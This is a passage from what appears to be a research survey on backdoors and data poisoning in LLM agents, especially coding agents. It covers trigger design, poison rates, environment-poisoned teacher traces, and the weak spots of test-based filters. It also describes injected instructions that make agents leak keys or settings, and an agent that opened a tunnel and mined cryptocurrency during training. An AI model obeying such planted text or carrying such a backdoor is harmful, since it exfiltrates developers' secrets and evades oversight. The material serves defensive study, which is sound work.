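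No model ever carried out the payload without the trigger. This is informative for the command-line attack, because a model could have fetched the attacker's program at any time. For the two passive attacks, the result was almost guaranteed, because the payload was to click on the trigger itself, and an agent cannot click a planted product or button that is not on the page. The same limitation applies to Yang and colleagues' observation attack, since an agent cannot buy an Adidas shoe that the store has not shown it.

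A backdoored coding agent would have to learn something harder. A phrase in a source file has no natural connection with uploading a developer's keys, so the model has to learn an arbitrary link. Because the agent could upload the keys in any session, the model also has to learn not to do so when the phrase is absent. Neither of the 2024 studies tested this with a trigger in an observation. The command-line attack came closest, since the phrase and the download were unrelated, but its trigger was in the user's request.

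### How much poison, and how long it lasts

The figure of 500 examples is small in absolute terms, but Wang and colleagues write that they poisoned half of the fine-tuning data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* rightly cautions against describing this as a tiny contamination of a pretraining corpus. A publisher could poison that large a share of the data, but someone who can only slip a few traces into another company's dataset could not. Yang and colleagues' experiment, with 50 poisoned traces among about 1,900, is more informative about the attacker with limited access.

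Wang and colleagues also varied the proportion of poisoned data for ChatGLM3-6B. Their percentages are hard to interpret because the results labelled 100 percent are identical to the main results, for which the stated figure is 50 percent. With AdaLoRA, cutting the labelled proportion from 100 to 20 percent reduced the attack's success rate from 85 to 35 percent on the command line, but only from 100 to 86 percent in the store and from 100 to 91 percent on web pages. With QLoRA, the success rate stayed at 97 percent or higher at every proportion tested.

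In *BadAgent*, reducing the amount of poisoned training data weakened the triggers in the environment less than the trigger in the request, the reverse of what Yang and colleagues found. The two studies used different tasks and payloads, however, and choosing a planted item from a list is probably easier to learn than writing out a command that downloads and runs a program. The studies therefore leave open whether a backdoor is inherently harder to train when its trigger is in an observation, or whether the difficulty depends mainly on what the agent must do next.

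Wang and colleagues tested whether the backdoor would last by training the poisoned models further on clean traces that did not overlap with the poisoned ones. They did this only for the command-line and store attacks, so the store attack was the only passive one they tested for persistence. After the extra training, the attacks still succeeded in 90 to 100 percent of trials. In the store, average success fell from about 95 percent to 94.4 percent, and it made little difference whether the defender knew which layers of the network the attacker had changed.

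The clean dataset was small. It had 30 percent of each task's traces, or roughly 60 command-line traces and 105 shopping traces, and the attacker had used more. A backdoor like this would probably survive if a user trained a downloaded model on a hundred or so examples of their own. We can't tell from this experiment whether it would survive thousands of examples, or training that aims to remove it.

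### Short tasks and weak agents

The agents in both studies did short tasks that required little reading. According to Zeng and colleagues, the shopping traces in AgentInstruct average 3.7 turns and the command-line traces 3.9. The web-navigation traces have only one, because the dataset cuts each browsing session into separate steps. The agent in *BadAgent*'s navigation test was therefore given a page and a list of earlier actions, and chose the next action from a set of options. A coding agent may read dozens of files and test logs in a session, and the trigger might be one line in the twentieth. These experiments could not show whether a trigger there would activate a backdoor, or whether the agent would then finish a long job convincingly.

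The agents also performed poorly. Yang and colleagues' clean model completed 11 percent of its command-line tasks and 28 percent of its database tasks, so their finding that poisoning did little harm to ordinary performance describes a model that usually failed. A capable coding agent's performance could fall further, and its users would be more likely to notice the drop.

Some of the *BadAgent* models also performed worse on their assigned tasks once triggered. One version of ChatGLM3-6B took the correct steps 61 percent of the time on ordinary command-line tasks and 37 percent on triggered ones, not counting the malicious step. These errors might have made a user suspicious even if they missed the download.

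The training examples also exposed the attack in the agent's written thoughts. In Wang and colleagues' command-line example, the agent writes that it has detected the trigger and must therefore download a file. The navigation example contains a similar admission. Anyone reading the thoughts would have caught the agent at once, but neither study tested whether people read them. This became important to both attackers and defenders in 2026, when agents often wrote long chains of reasoning before acting.

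The format of agents' actions has also changed since then. ReAct-style agents wrote their actions as text, and the program around the model, or harness, extracted the command from it by its own conventions. A backdoor trained for one harness might produce nothing usable in another. Most harnesses now accept structured tool calls, and Syros and colleagues point out that this makes a malicious action easier to transfer between harnesses. In that respect, the 2024 experiments understate the danger.

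In another respect, the 2024 experiments overstate the threat to coding agents, because the agents met their triggers in the same store, page layout and kind of task they had trained on. A coding agent will usually meet its trigger in a repository it has never seen. Some of the backdoors that Syros and colleagues trained in 2026 worked on tasks like those in the training data but never in unfamiliar repositories.

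## Poisoned training traces and hostile collection environments, 2025

The shopping and command-line agents of 2024 learned from AgentInstruct's 1,866 traces. Coding agents now learn from far larger datasets, which nobody will read in full before training. CoderForge-Preview, an open dataset that *SWE-Critix* (2026) draws on, holds 258,000 traces of work on 51,000 issues in 1,655 repositories, all produced by a single model, Qwen3-Coder-480B.

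Human demonstrations are expensive, so developers train student models to imitate traces produced by teacher models. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes a typical setup for code. Two teacher models explore a repository, edit its files, write and run tests, and revise their changes when the tests fail. The pipeline runs 3 to 12 attempts at each issue, records the teachers' reasoning and tool calls, and filters the results before training.

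In this setup, hostile text in the environment can cause the teacher model to produce poisoned examples, whereas the attackers of 2024 had to prepare such examples themselves.

### From a tampered test log to a learned rule

In a hypothetical case, a developer collects traces from the date library described earlier, which loads a package whose maintainer is hostile. Each step has a counterpart in published work.

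1. The maintainer adds a line to the warnings that the package prints. It tells AI agents to send the project's settings to an outside server as a compatibility check.
2. The teacher receives the leap-year task and runs the tests. The output contains the failing test and the planted line. The teacher sends the settings and then fixes the bug.
3. The pipeline runs the tests on the finished code. They pass, so it keeps the trace.
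4. The developer fine-tunes a student on this trace and thousands of others.
5. Months later, the student runs the tests in a different project that loads the same package, and sends that project's settings too.

Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning. They write the tampered observation as

$$o^\dagger = (o, t, j), \qquad \pi_\sigma(o^\dagger) = a^\dagger \ \text{ with high probability}$$

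where $o$ is the ordinary content, $t$ is the trigger and $j$ is the injected instruction. The teacher $\pi_\sigma$ (with weights $\sigma$) responds with the malicious action $a^\dagger$, and the pair $(o^\dagger, a^\dagger)$ goes into the training data.

The usual way of fine-tuning agents then turns the pair into a rule. Developers generally score the student only on the text that the agent produced. If $x_i$ is the $i$-th token (a word or piece of a word) in the trace, and $m_i$ is 1 for the agent's own tokens and 0 for everything else, the training loss is

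$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i:\,m_i=1} \log \pi_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* uses this loss for its coding agents. This suits the attacker, because the loss trains the student to reproduce what the teacher did after reading the hostile warning, but not to write the warning itself.

### Editing the traces directly

The main experiments on this subject are in *Malice in Agentland*, which Boisvert and colleagues released in October 2025, later expanded, and presented at the ACM CAIS conference in May 2026. Its two benchmarks are τ-Bench, which tests a customer-service agent that looks up and changes orders while talking to a simulated customer, and WebArena, which tests an agent that navigates websites. None of the tasks involve coding, so the results apply to coding agents only by analogy.

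In the simpler attack, the attacker sells or donates traces and can edit them. For τ-Bench, Boisvert and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model attempt 500 retail tasks ten times each, with GPT-4o playing the customer, and kept the successful conversations, which gave them 4,000 samples. In the poisoned samples, the returned customer record contained an extra paragraph resembling a privacy notice, and the agent immediately sent the customer's details to an outside server, then finished the task.

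For WebArena, the researchers started with about 45,000 single steps, each pairing a web page with the action an agent took on it. They copied some of these steps, hid a passage about web accessibility in each copied page, and replaced the action with a call that leaked the user's goal. An agent reading the page's structure would see the passage, but a human visitor would not.

These agents had to learn an arbitrary link between trigger and payload, unlike the 2024 agents, which clicked on the trigger itself. The main results show that the models learned to misbehave when triggered, but don't include a false-trigger rate, which would measure how often they misbehaved without the trigger.

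| Benchmark | Poisoned samples | Relative to the clean samples (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| τ-Bench | 80 | 2 | 1.02 |
| τ-Bench | 100 | 2.5 | 97.13 |
| WebArena | 225 | 0.5 | Above zero |
| WebArena | 454 | 1 | 99.1 |

On τ-Bench, the backdoor almost never worked with 80 poisoned samples and almost always worked with 100. A developer who found 80 poisoned samples in a dataset and confirmed that a model trained on them behaved well would have learned very little about the danger of 100. On WebArena, it took at least 225 samples to have any effect. The two counts measure different things, since a τ-Bench sample is a whole conversation and a WebArena sample is one step.

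Poisoning 2 percent of the data was enough to leak confidential information with over 80 percent success on WebArena, but it barely worked on τ-Bench, where 2 percent is 80 samples. The paper's ethics statement includes the WebArena result but does not limit it to that benchmark.

### Bigger models and unfamiliar tasks

Larger models were not more resistant to the attack. With 200 poisoned τ-Bench samples, it succeeded 47 percent of the time on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99 percent of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. With more poisoned samples, the success rate on the smallest model also rose above 99 percent. The largest model completed the most ordinary tasks, 52 percent compared with 33 percent for the smallest.

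Boisvert and colleagues also trained agents on poisoned retail conversations and tested them on airline bookings. Of their experiments, this one is the most similar to a coding agent that encounters its trigger in an unfamiliar repository. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Poison rate in the retail data (%) | 3B model, retail | 3B model, airline | 7B model, retail | 7B model, airline |
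|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47.0 | 1.0 | 99.7 | 82.1 |
| 25 | 99.7 | 36.8 | 100 | 91.0 |
| 50 | 100 | 54.6 | 100 | 98.1 |

The backdoor transferred to the new domain fairly well in the 7B model and poorly in the 3B model. In both models, the success rate on familiar tasks overstated how well the backdoor would work elsewhere, and the gap was large at low poison rates. Moving from shoe returns to flight changes is also a small change, because the agent still talks with a customer and looks up records through tools, whereas two repositories may share neither a language nor a layout.

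Boisvert and colleagues describe the poisoned models as matching clean ones on ordinary work, but the 7B model completed 41.7 percent of retail tasks after clean training and 35.4 percent after training with 5 percent poison. The margins of error are wide enough for this difference to be chance, and models with more poison did slightly better. The developer has no clean version to compare with and sees only that fine-tuning raised task completion from 22.6 percent to 35.4 percent, which looks like a good result.

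### Which triggers and payloads a model learns easily

On WebArena, a meaningful trigger worked better than a random-looking one. Boisvert and colleagues compared their passage about accessibility with a string of made-up request and session identifiers, which an attacker might prefer because nobody would produce it by accident. At a poison rate of 5 percent and a trigger length of 100 tokens, the passage succeeded 98.2 percent of the time and the string 8.4 percent. Raising the poison rate to 25 percent increased the string's success rate to 59.0 percent but cut the agent's success on ordinary tasks from 21.6 to 11.4 percent.

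Trigger length had no consistent effect. A 500-token version of the meaningful trigger did somewhat worse than the short one at 5 percent poisoning, but both reached nearly 100 percent success at 25 percent.

Their explanation is that random strings lack the patterns of natural language, so the model needs more examples to connect them with an action. This is plausible, but the random trigger may also have looked too ordinary. Web pages are full of request identifiers and session codes, which a model learns to ignore, whereas an essay about accessibility in the middle of an order page is unusual. If ordinariness was the problem, it would be harder to train a coding agent to respond to a trigger that resembles a commit hash or build number, since both fill the logs it reads, than to an odd sentence in a comment.

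In a further test, the triggered agent went to a website of the attacker's choice instead of leaking data. With 5 percent of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 69 percent of the time, and the agent completed only 5 percent of its tasks because going to the wrong website usually meant abandoning the job. Leaking data takes one extra call and does not disrupt the rest of the task, so it is easier to hide and, at least in these tests, easier to train into the agent.

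### When the teacher writes the poison

In the τ-Bench experiment on environment poisoning, the attacker controlled one of the teacher's tools, a compliance logger that looked legitimate. Its output contained instructions to send the customer's personal details to a remote server. The teacher followed these instructions, which produced 200 poisoned samples among 4,000 (5 percent).

The WebArena version had to pass two filters. Boisvert and colleagues used an existing method to collect traces without predefined tasks. Hundreds of explorer agents, each with a different personality, browse websites for up to 40 steps. Every four steps, a second model reads a summary of what the explorer has done and writes a goal that would explain it. A third model then scores how well the trace fits that goal, and the pipeline keeps only high-scoring traces. All three roles use Llama-3.1-70B.

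The researchers planted a notice in some pages telling AI agents that the content would stay unavailable until they registered their goal at a certain address. Explorers that obeyed made the call and continued browsing. The filters let through 1,242 poisoned samples among 54,000, or 2.3 percent. They were designed to remove aimless wandering, and an agent that registers its goal and then looks up an order appears to have a purpose. The samples probably also passed because the goal was written afterward to fit whatever the explorer had done.

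After training, the τ-Bench student carried out the payload in 100 percent of trials and the WebArena student in 91.65 percent. Their completion rates on ordinary tasks also rose, from 22.6 to 43.8 percent for the τ-Bench student and from 0.6 to 16.3 percent for the WebArena student. Screening the data with off-the-shelf guardrail models would have left enough poisoned samples for the attack to remain a threat.

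The formula treats the trigger $t$ and the instruction $j$ as separate, but in the experiment they were the same text. At test time the researchers showed the student the same notice that had fooled the teacher, and even an untrained student sometimes obeyed that notice. The success rates therefore show that a hostile environment can make a student far more likely to obey one particular injection, but not that the student would act on a subtle trigger with no instruction beside it.

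For a hidden backdoor, it matters most whether the student would respond to $t$ without $j$. If every poisoned trace contains both, the student can learn from either, and $j$, the explicit instruction, is more obvious. A developer's own cleaning could change this. *TrajLong* (2026) trains models on traces of real users' software and office work, and its cleaning steps include refining the content of tool responses. If such a step deleted a suspicious instruction but kept the teacher's response to it, the trace would show the agent leaking data for no visible reason, right after an innocent-looking phrase. That trace would be a better backdoor example than any the attacker could have collected, so it is safer to discard the whole trace.

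### How much of a dataset one repository can reach

An agent that explores the web to collect training traces can land on a page the attacker controls. A teacher model that generates coding traces works in repositories the developer selected, so an attacker has to get text into one of those repositories or into a package it loads.

*SWE-Next* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) started from 3,971 repositories and 102,582 pairs of commits from merged pull requests, and produced 2,308 usable tasks, fewer than one per repository. A single merged change would therefore be unlikely to become a training task. But the attacker doesn't need that exact change to be selected, because any later task from the same repository includes the repository's files, and with them the planted comment.

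A single repository can supply quite a few traces once it is included in a dataset. CoderForge-Preview has an average of about 156 traces per repository, of which about 94 passed their tests. The dataset in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) has 71,000 traces from 5,200 repositories, or about 14 each. The 94 passing traces from an average CoderForge-Preview repository come close to the τ-Bench threshold of 100 samples, but they make up only 0.06 percent of the 155,000 successful traces, far below the 2.5 percent at which the τ-Bench backdoor worked. These experiments can't show whether the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the data, so it is unclear which comparison is the right one.

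Both comparisons also assume that the teacher reads the planted text in every trace, which it won't. A comment in a module unrelated to the bug may never enter the context. The teacher is more likely to read text that the test suite prints, because nearly every trace includes a test run. Sampling rules reduce the numbers further. *SWE-Critix*, which trains models to judge coding traces, puts at most one successful and one failed trace per issue into its fine-tuning set, and CoderForge-Preview has about 31 issues per repository.

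The attacker faces two further obstacles. First, coding pipelines usually run the teacher in a container, a sealed copy of the repository and its dependencies from some past date, so the attacker must have planted the text before the container was built. Second, the teacher must obey the planted text. The web explorers ran on a model from 2024, but newer models do not yet seem harder to fool. In *Trojan Horse* (2026), poisoned repositories got current coding agents to insert backdoors into code 88.2 percent of the time, even with part of the attack method switched off.

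### A backdoor built from coding traces

None of these studies ran the whole attack on code, from a planted comment through a deceived teacher to a backdoored student. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* tests the second half directly. It uses 2,345 pairs of examples built from traces in SWE-smith, a public collection of software-engineering work. In each pair, one example has a particular comment inserted at a random line of the code the agent is reading, and the agent's next action is a command that uploads the project's secrets file. The other example has no inserted comment and keeps the agent's normal next action.

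Three Qwen coding models trained on these pairs produced the upload in all 100 triggered tests. The tests used tasks the models had not seen, though possibly from repositories they had seen. Each test stopped after the model's next action, so it measured whether the model would issue the command, not whether the whole session would look normal.

The backdoor severely reduced the strongest model's performance on ordinary work. The 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7 percent of the issues in SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports, before the backdoor was added and 6.7 percent afterwards. The two smaller models had solved none before and improved slightly. The perfect attack success rate is less impressive because a user would notice if a capable coding model lost four-fifths of its ability.

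This attacker also had much more control over the training data than a repository owner would. Half of the training examples were malicious, and each was paired with a clean one to teach the model exactly what to react to. A deceived teacher model would not produce such neatly paired data. Further training on clean data by the next developer removed most of the effect. The experiment shows that a model can learn an arbitrary link between a code comment and a harmful command from realistic coding traces. It does not show whether traces from a deceived teacher would be enough to teach that link.

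### Filters that check only the finished code

The most common quality filter for coding traces is whether the final code passes its tests. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), for example, describes a released model whose developers mined tasks from GitHub and used the traces that passed as fine-tuning data. Running tests is a stricter check than asking a model to grade the work, but it covers only the final code, not the agent's other actions. A trace in which the agent uploads the developer's keys and then fixes a bug would therefore pass the filter.

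*AuraForge* (2026) keeps a trace only if the resulting program passes both functional and security tests, which should remove traces that teach insecure programming. But if the security tests also examine only the code, they will miss a trace in which the agent steals a key, because the theft doesn't change the program.

Many traces can't be tested. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) gathered more than 180,000 tasks from over 3,500 repositories, and 13,500 of the tasks came with an environment in which the code would run. It used the rest to collect traces in which the teacher reads and edits code without executing anything. This teacher never sees a hostile test log but still reads code comments, which can also be hostile, and the developer has no test results to filter the traces by.

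Some developers check more than whether the agent passed the task. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), on training models for security work, audits each trace for leaked answers and reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating), and people review the doubtful cases. The same kind of audit could look for actions that the task didn't call for. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) has the harness record everything the agent does, blocks outgoing traffic, and checks how the agent did the task against evidence the agent can't alter. Before release, each task must also give a score of zero to a set of scripted cheats. It would make sense to add a cheat that leaks a dummy key.

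Checking traces one at a time can miss a skewed collection in which every trace is fine, as the translation-service attack of 2024 had already shown. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) compared filtered traces from a teacher with an unsafe bias to traces from the unmodified model. A simple classifier that counted words separated the two sets perfectly, mainly by style, since the biased teacher wrote plans of 9 to 14 words and the unmodified model wrote about 65. The study couldn't establish how the bias reached the student model. One possibility it raises is that the filter passed the bias on through which prompts it kept.

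### Tasks that reward the flaw

So far, the poisoned traces have passed the tests because the tests did not check for the poison. An attacker who supplies the tasks can also write tests that only a flawed program will pass.

Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, tested poisoned practice tasks on coding agents that improve themselves by attempting such tasks and then rewriting their own tools and instructions. The poisoned tasks required code that fetches a web page over a secure connection. Every test server presented a certificate that a careful program should reject, so the code could pass only by skipping the check. The scoring made no reference to certificates. A clean version of the tasks differed only in that its servers had valid certificates.

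One of the agents, Hyperagents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote itself instructions that frequently switched off the certificate check, and then applied them to ordinary tasks. Without this check, an eavesdropper can impersonate the website the code connects to. The flaw often persisted after the agent practised on clean tasks.

The researchers first tried five kinds of flaw but took only two to full experiments, and one of those worked much less well than the other. Another agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine, picked up the certificate flaw only after they rewrote one of its internal prompts to encourage reusable snippets of code, which a real attacker could not do. The original prompt, a request for general improvements, seems to have protected it.

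These experiments never changed the model's weights, so the flaw was not a backdoor in the model. But the same tasks could go into a trace-collection pipeline. A teacher that solved them would produce traces that pass every functional test because they contain the flaw, and a student trained on those traces would learn to skip the check. AuraForge's security tests would help if one of them covered this mistake.

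### Reinforcement learning and live sessions

Many developers follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. Boisvert and colleagues took a τ-Bench model whose training data was 5 percent poisoned and trained it further on 200 clean retail tasks, rewarding it only for completing them. Its success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 35.4 percent to about 45 percent, and the attack success rate stayed above 99 percent. They point out that rewarding the outcome does not discourage a payload that doesn't interfere with the task. The trigger was also absent from the 200 tasks, so, as in *Sleeper Agents*, there was no bad behaviour for the training to correct.

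Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a backdoor already present in a model. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) studies a poisoned model that contacts the attacker's server through ordinary tool calls while a developer is training it. The server can record the requests, which may reveal private details of the training tasks, and return any response the attacker chooses. If those responses help the model earn rewards, training reinforces the habits that come with them, and the resulting biases appear later even when the model doesn't contact the server. The attacker needs the training environment to give the model internet access, but doesn't need access to the training data or the reward.

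Such environments are common, and developers don't always watch them. The same study cites Alibaba's ROME agent, which during reinforcement learning opened a tunnel to an outside machine and diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had planted this behaviour. The training monitors did not detect it, and Alibaba learned of it from firewall alerts.

Some companies now train on real users' sessions. Cursor says in *Real-time RL for Composer* that it trains its coding model on live use because simulated users are never quite accurate, and that it can produce a new checkpoint every five hours. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) allows training on prompts, suggestions and code snippets from individual Copilot accounts starting April 24, unless the user opts out. The data may come from work in private repositories, but GitHub does not train on their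 stored contents, and business accounts are exempt.

Training on live sessions instead of in sealed containers exposes the agent to whatever the user has open, including packages updated that morning. An attacker who put hostile text in a popular package could reach many sessions without knowing anything about the training pipeline. The effect would depend on how the company turns sessions into rewards. A user who notices the agent doing something odd may well reject the result, which a test suite would not do. But with a new checkpoint every five hours, people have little time to investigate before the next model is out.

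## Triggers made from sequences, coding style and project identity, 2025 to mid-2026

Most of the backdoors described so far are triggered by one piece of text, such as a brand name or a planted notice. From late 2025, researchers tried subtler triggers: several events in the right order, the formatting of a whole file, or the project the agent is working on. These triggers contain no odd phrase that a defender could search for. They are also harder for models to learn, and some models learned them much better than others.

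### Why agents suit subtle triggers

An attacker usually has to get a cue into the user's message to trigger a backdoored chatbot, and users know what they typed. A coding agent mostly reads text that outsiders can write and the user may never see. The developer of the date library, who asked for a bug fix, will probably read only the agent's closing message and perhaps the changed lines.

A session also gives the trigger many chances to appear. An agent may read 40 files and command outputs while fixing one bug, so the attacker doesn't need to know which file it will open first. The same arithmetic can hurt the attacker. If each of 40 observations has a 0.1 percent chance of setting off the payload by mistake, about 4 percent of ordinary sessions will contain a false trigger:

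$$1-(1-0.001)^{40}\approx 0.04$$

Requiring several cues at once makes a backdoor less likely to trigger by accident and harder to find by testing. Suppose three cues each appear independently in 1 percent of all coding sessions. All three then appear together in one session in a million, and a tester who runs 10,000 varied sessions has about a 1 percent chance of seeing the combination. But if the cues are the target company's formatter, build tool and directory layout, they appear together in nearly every session there. The year-and-code condition in *Sleeper Agents* was a simple combination of cues.

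Attackers can use a trigger to choose their victims, but a narrow trigger limits the damage. Banerjee, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, imagines a backdoor that adds subtle bugs whenever a codebase looks American, but doubts that it would get through pre-release testing undetected because so many tests would trigger it. A backdoor triggered by an obscure phrase is easier to hide but affects only code containing that phrase. Banerjee suggests that spies could plant the phrase in codebases they have already broken into, which would give them a lasting source of new flaws in the places they care about.

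The *FloatDoor* backdoor targets victims by their computing platform and needs no trigger text. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and different chips add them in different orders, so the same model gives very slightly different results on each. One adapter amplifies these differences, and a second links the chosen platform's pattern to the malicious behaviour. An auditor who tests the model on one type of chip could miss the backdoor and approve the model for a customer who runs it on another.

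The model learns the trigger condition only from examples, which makes the attacker's task harder. If every poisoned example comes from one C project and every clean example is in Python, the model can fit the data perfectly by reacting to any C code. The attacker therefore has to add near misses, which resemble the trigger but are paired with normal behaviour. A trigger with three cues has seven incomplete combinations to cover, including the one with no cues. Only an attacker with a lot of control over the training data, such as a malicious publisher, can easily do this.

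### Cues in a fixed order

Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Trigger*, trained agents to respond to a sequence of three cues. The agents worked in WebShop, the simulated store from the 2024 experiments, and the payload was to buy the most expensive item. The attack goes like this:

1. The user's request contains a rare token. The agent ignores what the user wants and takes a first step toward the expensive item.
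2. The page that comes back contains the second cue, so the agent takes the next step.
3. The following page contains the third cue, and the agent takes the last step.

Write $t_k$ for the $k$-th cue, $o$ for what the agent has just read, and $S$ for the set of cues it has already acted on. The agent takes the $k$-th malicious step only if

$$t_k \in o \quad\text{and}\quad S = \{t_1,\dots,t_{k-1}\}$$

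The new cue must appear after all the earlier ones. If a cue is missing or arrives too early, the agent takes a step back instead. Qiu and colleagues taught this using clean traces, complete chains, broken chains and out-of-order chains. For the third step, their training data included all seven incomplete combinations.

They tested four text models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 393 traces. Each malicious step succeeded at least 95 percent of the time. The false-trigger rate was zero in nearly every test and at most 4 percent, which occurred when one model saw the third cue without the other two. Llama 3.1, the weakest model, had success rates of 99, 98 and 95 percent on the three steps, which would give about 92 percent for the whole chain if its failures were independent. For a fifth model, which also reads images, the published results list the last step's success rate as 100 percent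 in one place and 75 percent in another.

The chain is easier to trigger than three independent cues would be. The agent's first malicious step produces the second cue, and its second step produces the third, so the attacker mostly needs to supply the first. That first cue is in the user's request, which Qiu and colleagues assume the attacker has written. They did not test whether the chain could start from something in the environment, as it would have to if someone attacked a coding agent through its repository.

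In an attack that steered the agent toward one brand, the researchers replaced the rare token with an ordinary English word. The attack worked every time in their tests, with no false triggers. When they used a different rare token and targeted a price range, an incomplete chain set off the payload 20 percent of the time. Because both the word and the target changed, we can't tell which caused the difference, but a rare token doesn't guarantee a precise trigger.

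The backdoor also made some agents better at their tasks. The table shows the share of shopping tasks completed by models trained on only clean traces and by models trained on the backdoor mixture. In the "blank page" test, the agent's first page was empty. In the "random pages" test, each page had a 30 percent chance of being replaced with an unrelated one.

| Model | Normal store: clean / backdoored (%) | Blank page: clean / backdoored (%) | Random pages: clean / backdoored (%) |
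|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | 56 / 68 | 59 / 61 | 39 / 47 |
| AgentEvol-7B | 78 / 80 | 55 / 78 | 55 / 59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 / 10 | 22 / 10 | 8 / 7 |

The gains probably came from the broken chains, which gave the agent practice in backing out when a page was not what it expected. Clean traces from expert shoppers contain few such moments. Benign training on error recovery might help just as much, but Qiu and colleagues did not include a model trained that way for comparison.

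The improvement is also narrower than they suggest. Only the two models that had already trained on WebShop did better than their clean versions. Even for those, much of the advantage with random pages came from runs in which no random page appeared. When one did appear, the backdoored AgentLM finished 1.8 percent of its tasks and the backdoored AgentEvol 8.8 percent, compared with zero for the clean versions. The blank-page result for AgentEvol is better evidence of robustness. Still, a user choosing between the clean and backdoored AgentLM by score would have picked the backdoored one.

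### Planning, memory and tools

The cues in the shopping chain came from the request and web pages, but an agent also reads its own plans and saved notes. In *BackdoorAgent*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three channels through which an attack can enter: the agent's planning text, the memory it retrieves, and the output of its tools. They adapted seven published attacks and ran them on four kinds of task, one of which was writing code, running it and revising it based on the results. In the coding task, the attacker wanted the agent to do something destructive, such as deleting a database.

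Each attack altered the text in one channel while the agent was running. This let the researchers include closed models they could not retrain, but the results cover attacks through channels, not backdoors in weights. The table gives the average attack success rates.

| Model family | Planning (%) | Memory (%) | Tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 43.6 | 78.0 | 60.3 |
| Claude | 10.4 | 54.8 | 23.1 |
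| Gemini | 39.5 | 75.4 | 49.0 |
| Qwen | 35.4 | 55.5 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek | 27.8 | 38.9 | 42.2 |

Memory was the most effective channel for every model family except DeepSeek. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the agent repeatedly retrieving a poisoned note, which gives the note many chances to influence it. A trained backdoor might benefit in the same way if its trigger were in a file that the harness reloads every session.

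The averages hide large differences within each channel. On the coding task, one of the two tool attacks succeeded about 74 percent of the time against the five closed models, and the other about 6 percent. Memory attacks on the same task and models succeeded 59 to 98 percent of the time. The averages also exclude the web-browsing task, where no attack on GPT-4o mini succeeded more than 9 percent of the time. The study supports the idea that repeated exposure helps an attacker, but it does not establish a general ranking of planning, memory and tools.

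### Formatting as the trigger

Many Python programmers use a formatter, a program that decides where lines break and how arguments line up. Formatters such as Black and Yapf lay out code in recognisably different ways without changing what it does. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) trained models to write insecure code when the surrounding file had one formatter's style. They presented the work at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

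Tran and colleagues looked at the 100 most popular Python repositories on GitHub, and of those that contained code and accepted contributions, 68 percent required a particular coding style. In such a project, every file that follows the rules contains the trigger, so nobody has to plant it, and no individual line looks suspicious. The attacker publishes a poisoned model and waits for people with the right formatter to use it, or targets a particular developer by first working out their style from public code.

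Ordinary code models did not reliably tell coding styles apart, so the researchers first trained theirs on more than 100,000 real scripts in five styles. They then trained it on a poisoned set of between 13,600 and 32,700 examples, half of them benign, for one type of security flaw. Each script had a counterpart with the trigger added or removed and the answer switched between secure and insecure. When they combined the style examples and the poisoned examples in a single round of training, the model learned almost no malicious behavior, which they attribute to the style examples overwhelming the poisoned ones. The customer-service backdoor of Boisvert and colleagues needed only about 100 poisoned conversations, but its trigger was a fixed passage.

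The table shows how often a poisoned 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote code with the intended flaw. In each cell, the first figure is for prompts in Yapf's style, which is the trigger, and the second is for unformatted prompts.

| Flaw | Generated test scripts (%) | Real scripts suited to the flaw (%) | Random real scripts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor input validation | 94.9 / 3.2 | 90.9 / 5.8 | 46.8 / 1.4 |
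| Access to files outside a permitted folder | 87.6 / 12.8 | 64.8 / 5.4 | 29.8 / 0.0 |
| Injected system commands | 93.0 / 24.4 | 80.9 / 3.6 | 30.8 / 0.4 |
| Malicious scripts in web pages | 94.1 / 17.7 | 95.2 / 9.5 | 83.2 / 0.6 |
| Injected database commands | 67.2 / 25.3 | 35.3 / 1.1 | 1.0 / 0.0 |

The widely quoted figure of 95 percent is for the easiest flaw, on scripts generated in the same way as the training data. On random real scripts the rate fell by half, and for database flaws it fell almost to zero. It probably fell partly because a script that never touches a database gives the model little chance to write an insecure query. False triggers don't account for all of the high second figures on generated scripts, because the original model also wrote many of these flaws. For file access, the original model's rate on unformatted prompts was 29.3 percent, higher than the poisoned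 model's 12.8 percent.

These tests of the untriggered model are fairly easy to pass, because they compare formatted code with unformatted code. An attacker targeting only one formatter's users would also need the backdoor to stay inactive for users of other formatters. The researchers used the same scanner, CodeQL, to choose the vulnerable training examples and to score the results, so the model may partly have learned to write code that CodeQL flags. Nobody tried to exploit the flaws.

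Coding style worked better as a trigger than a fixed phrase of the kind used in *Sleeper Agents*. For input validation, the phrase produced the flaw in 84.0 percent of generated scripts with the trigger and 7.8 percent of those without it. On random real scripts, the phrase worked 7.2 percent of the time, compared with 46.8 percent for style. Tran and colleagues suggest that style is easier for the model to detect because it runs through the whole file, whereas a phrase appears once. If they are right, a trigger can be inconspicuous to a human reader and still be easy for the model to detect.

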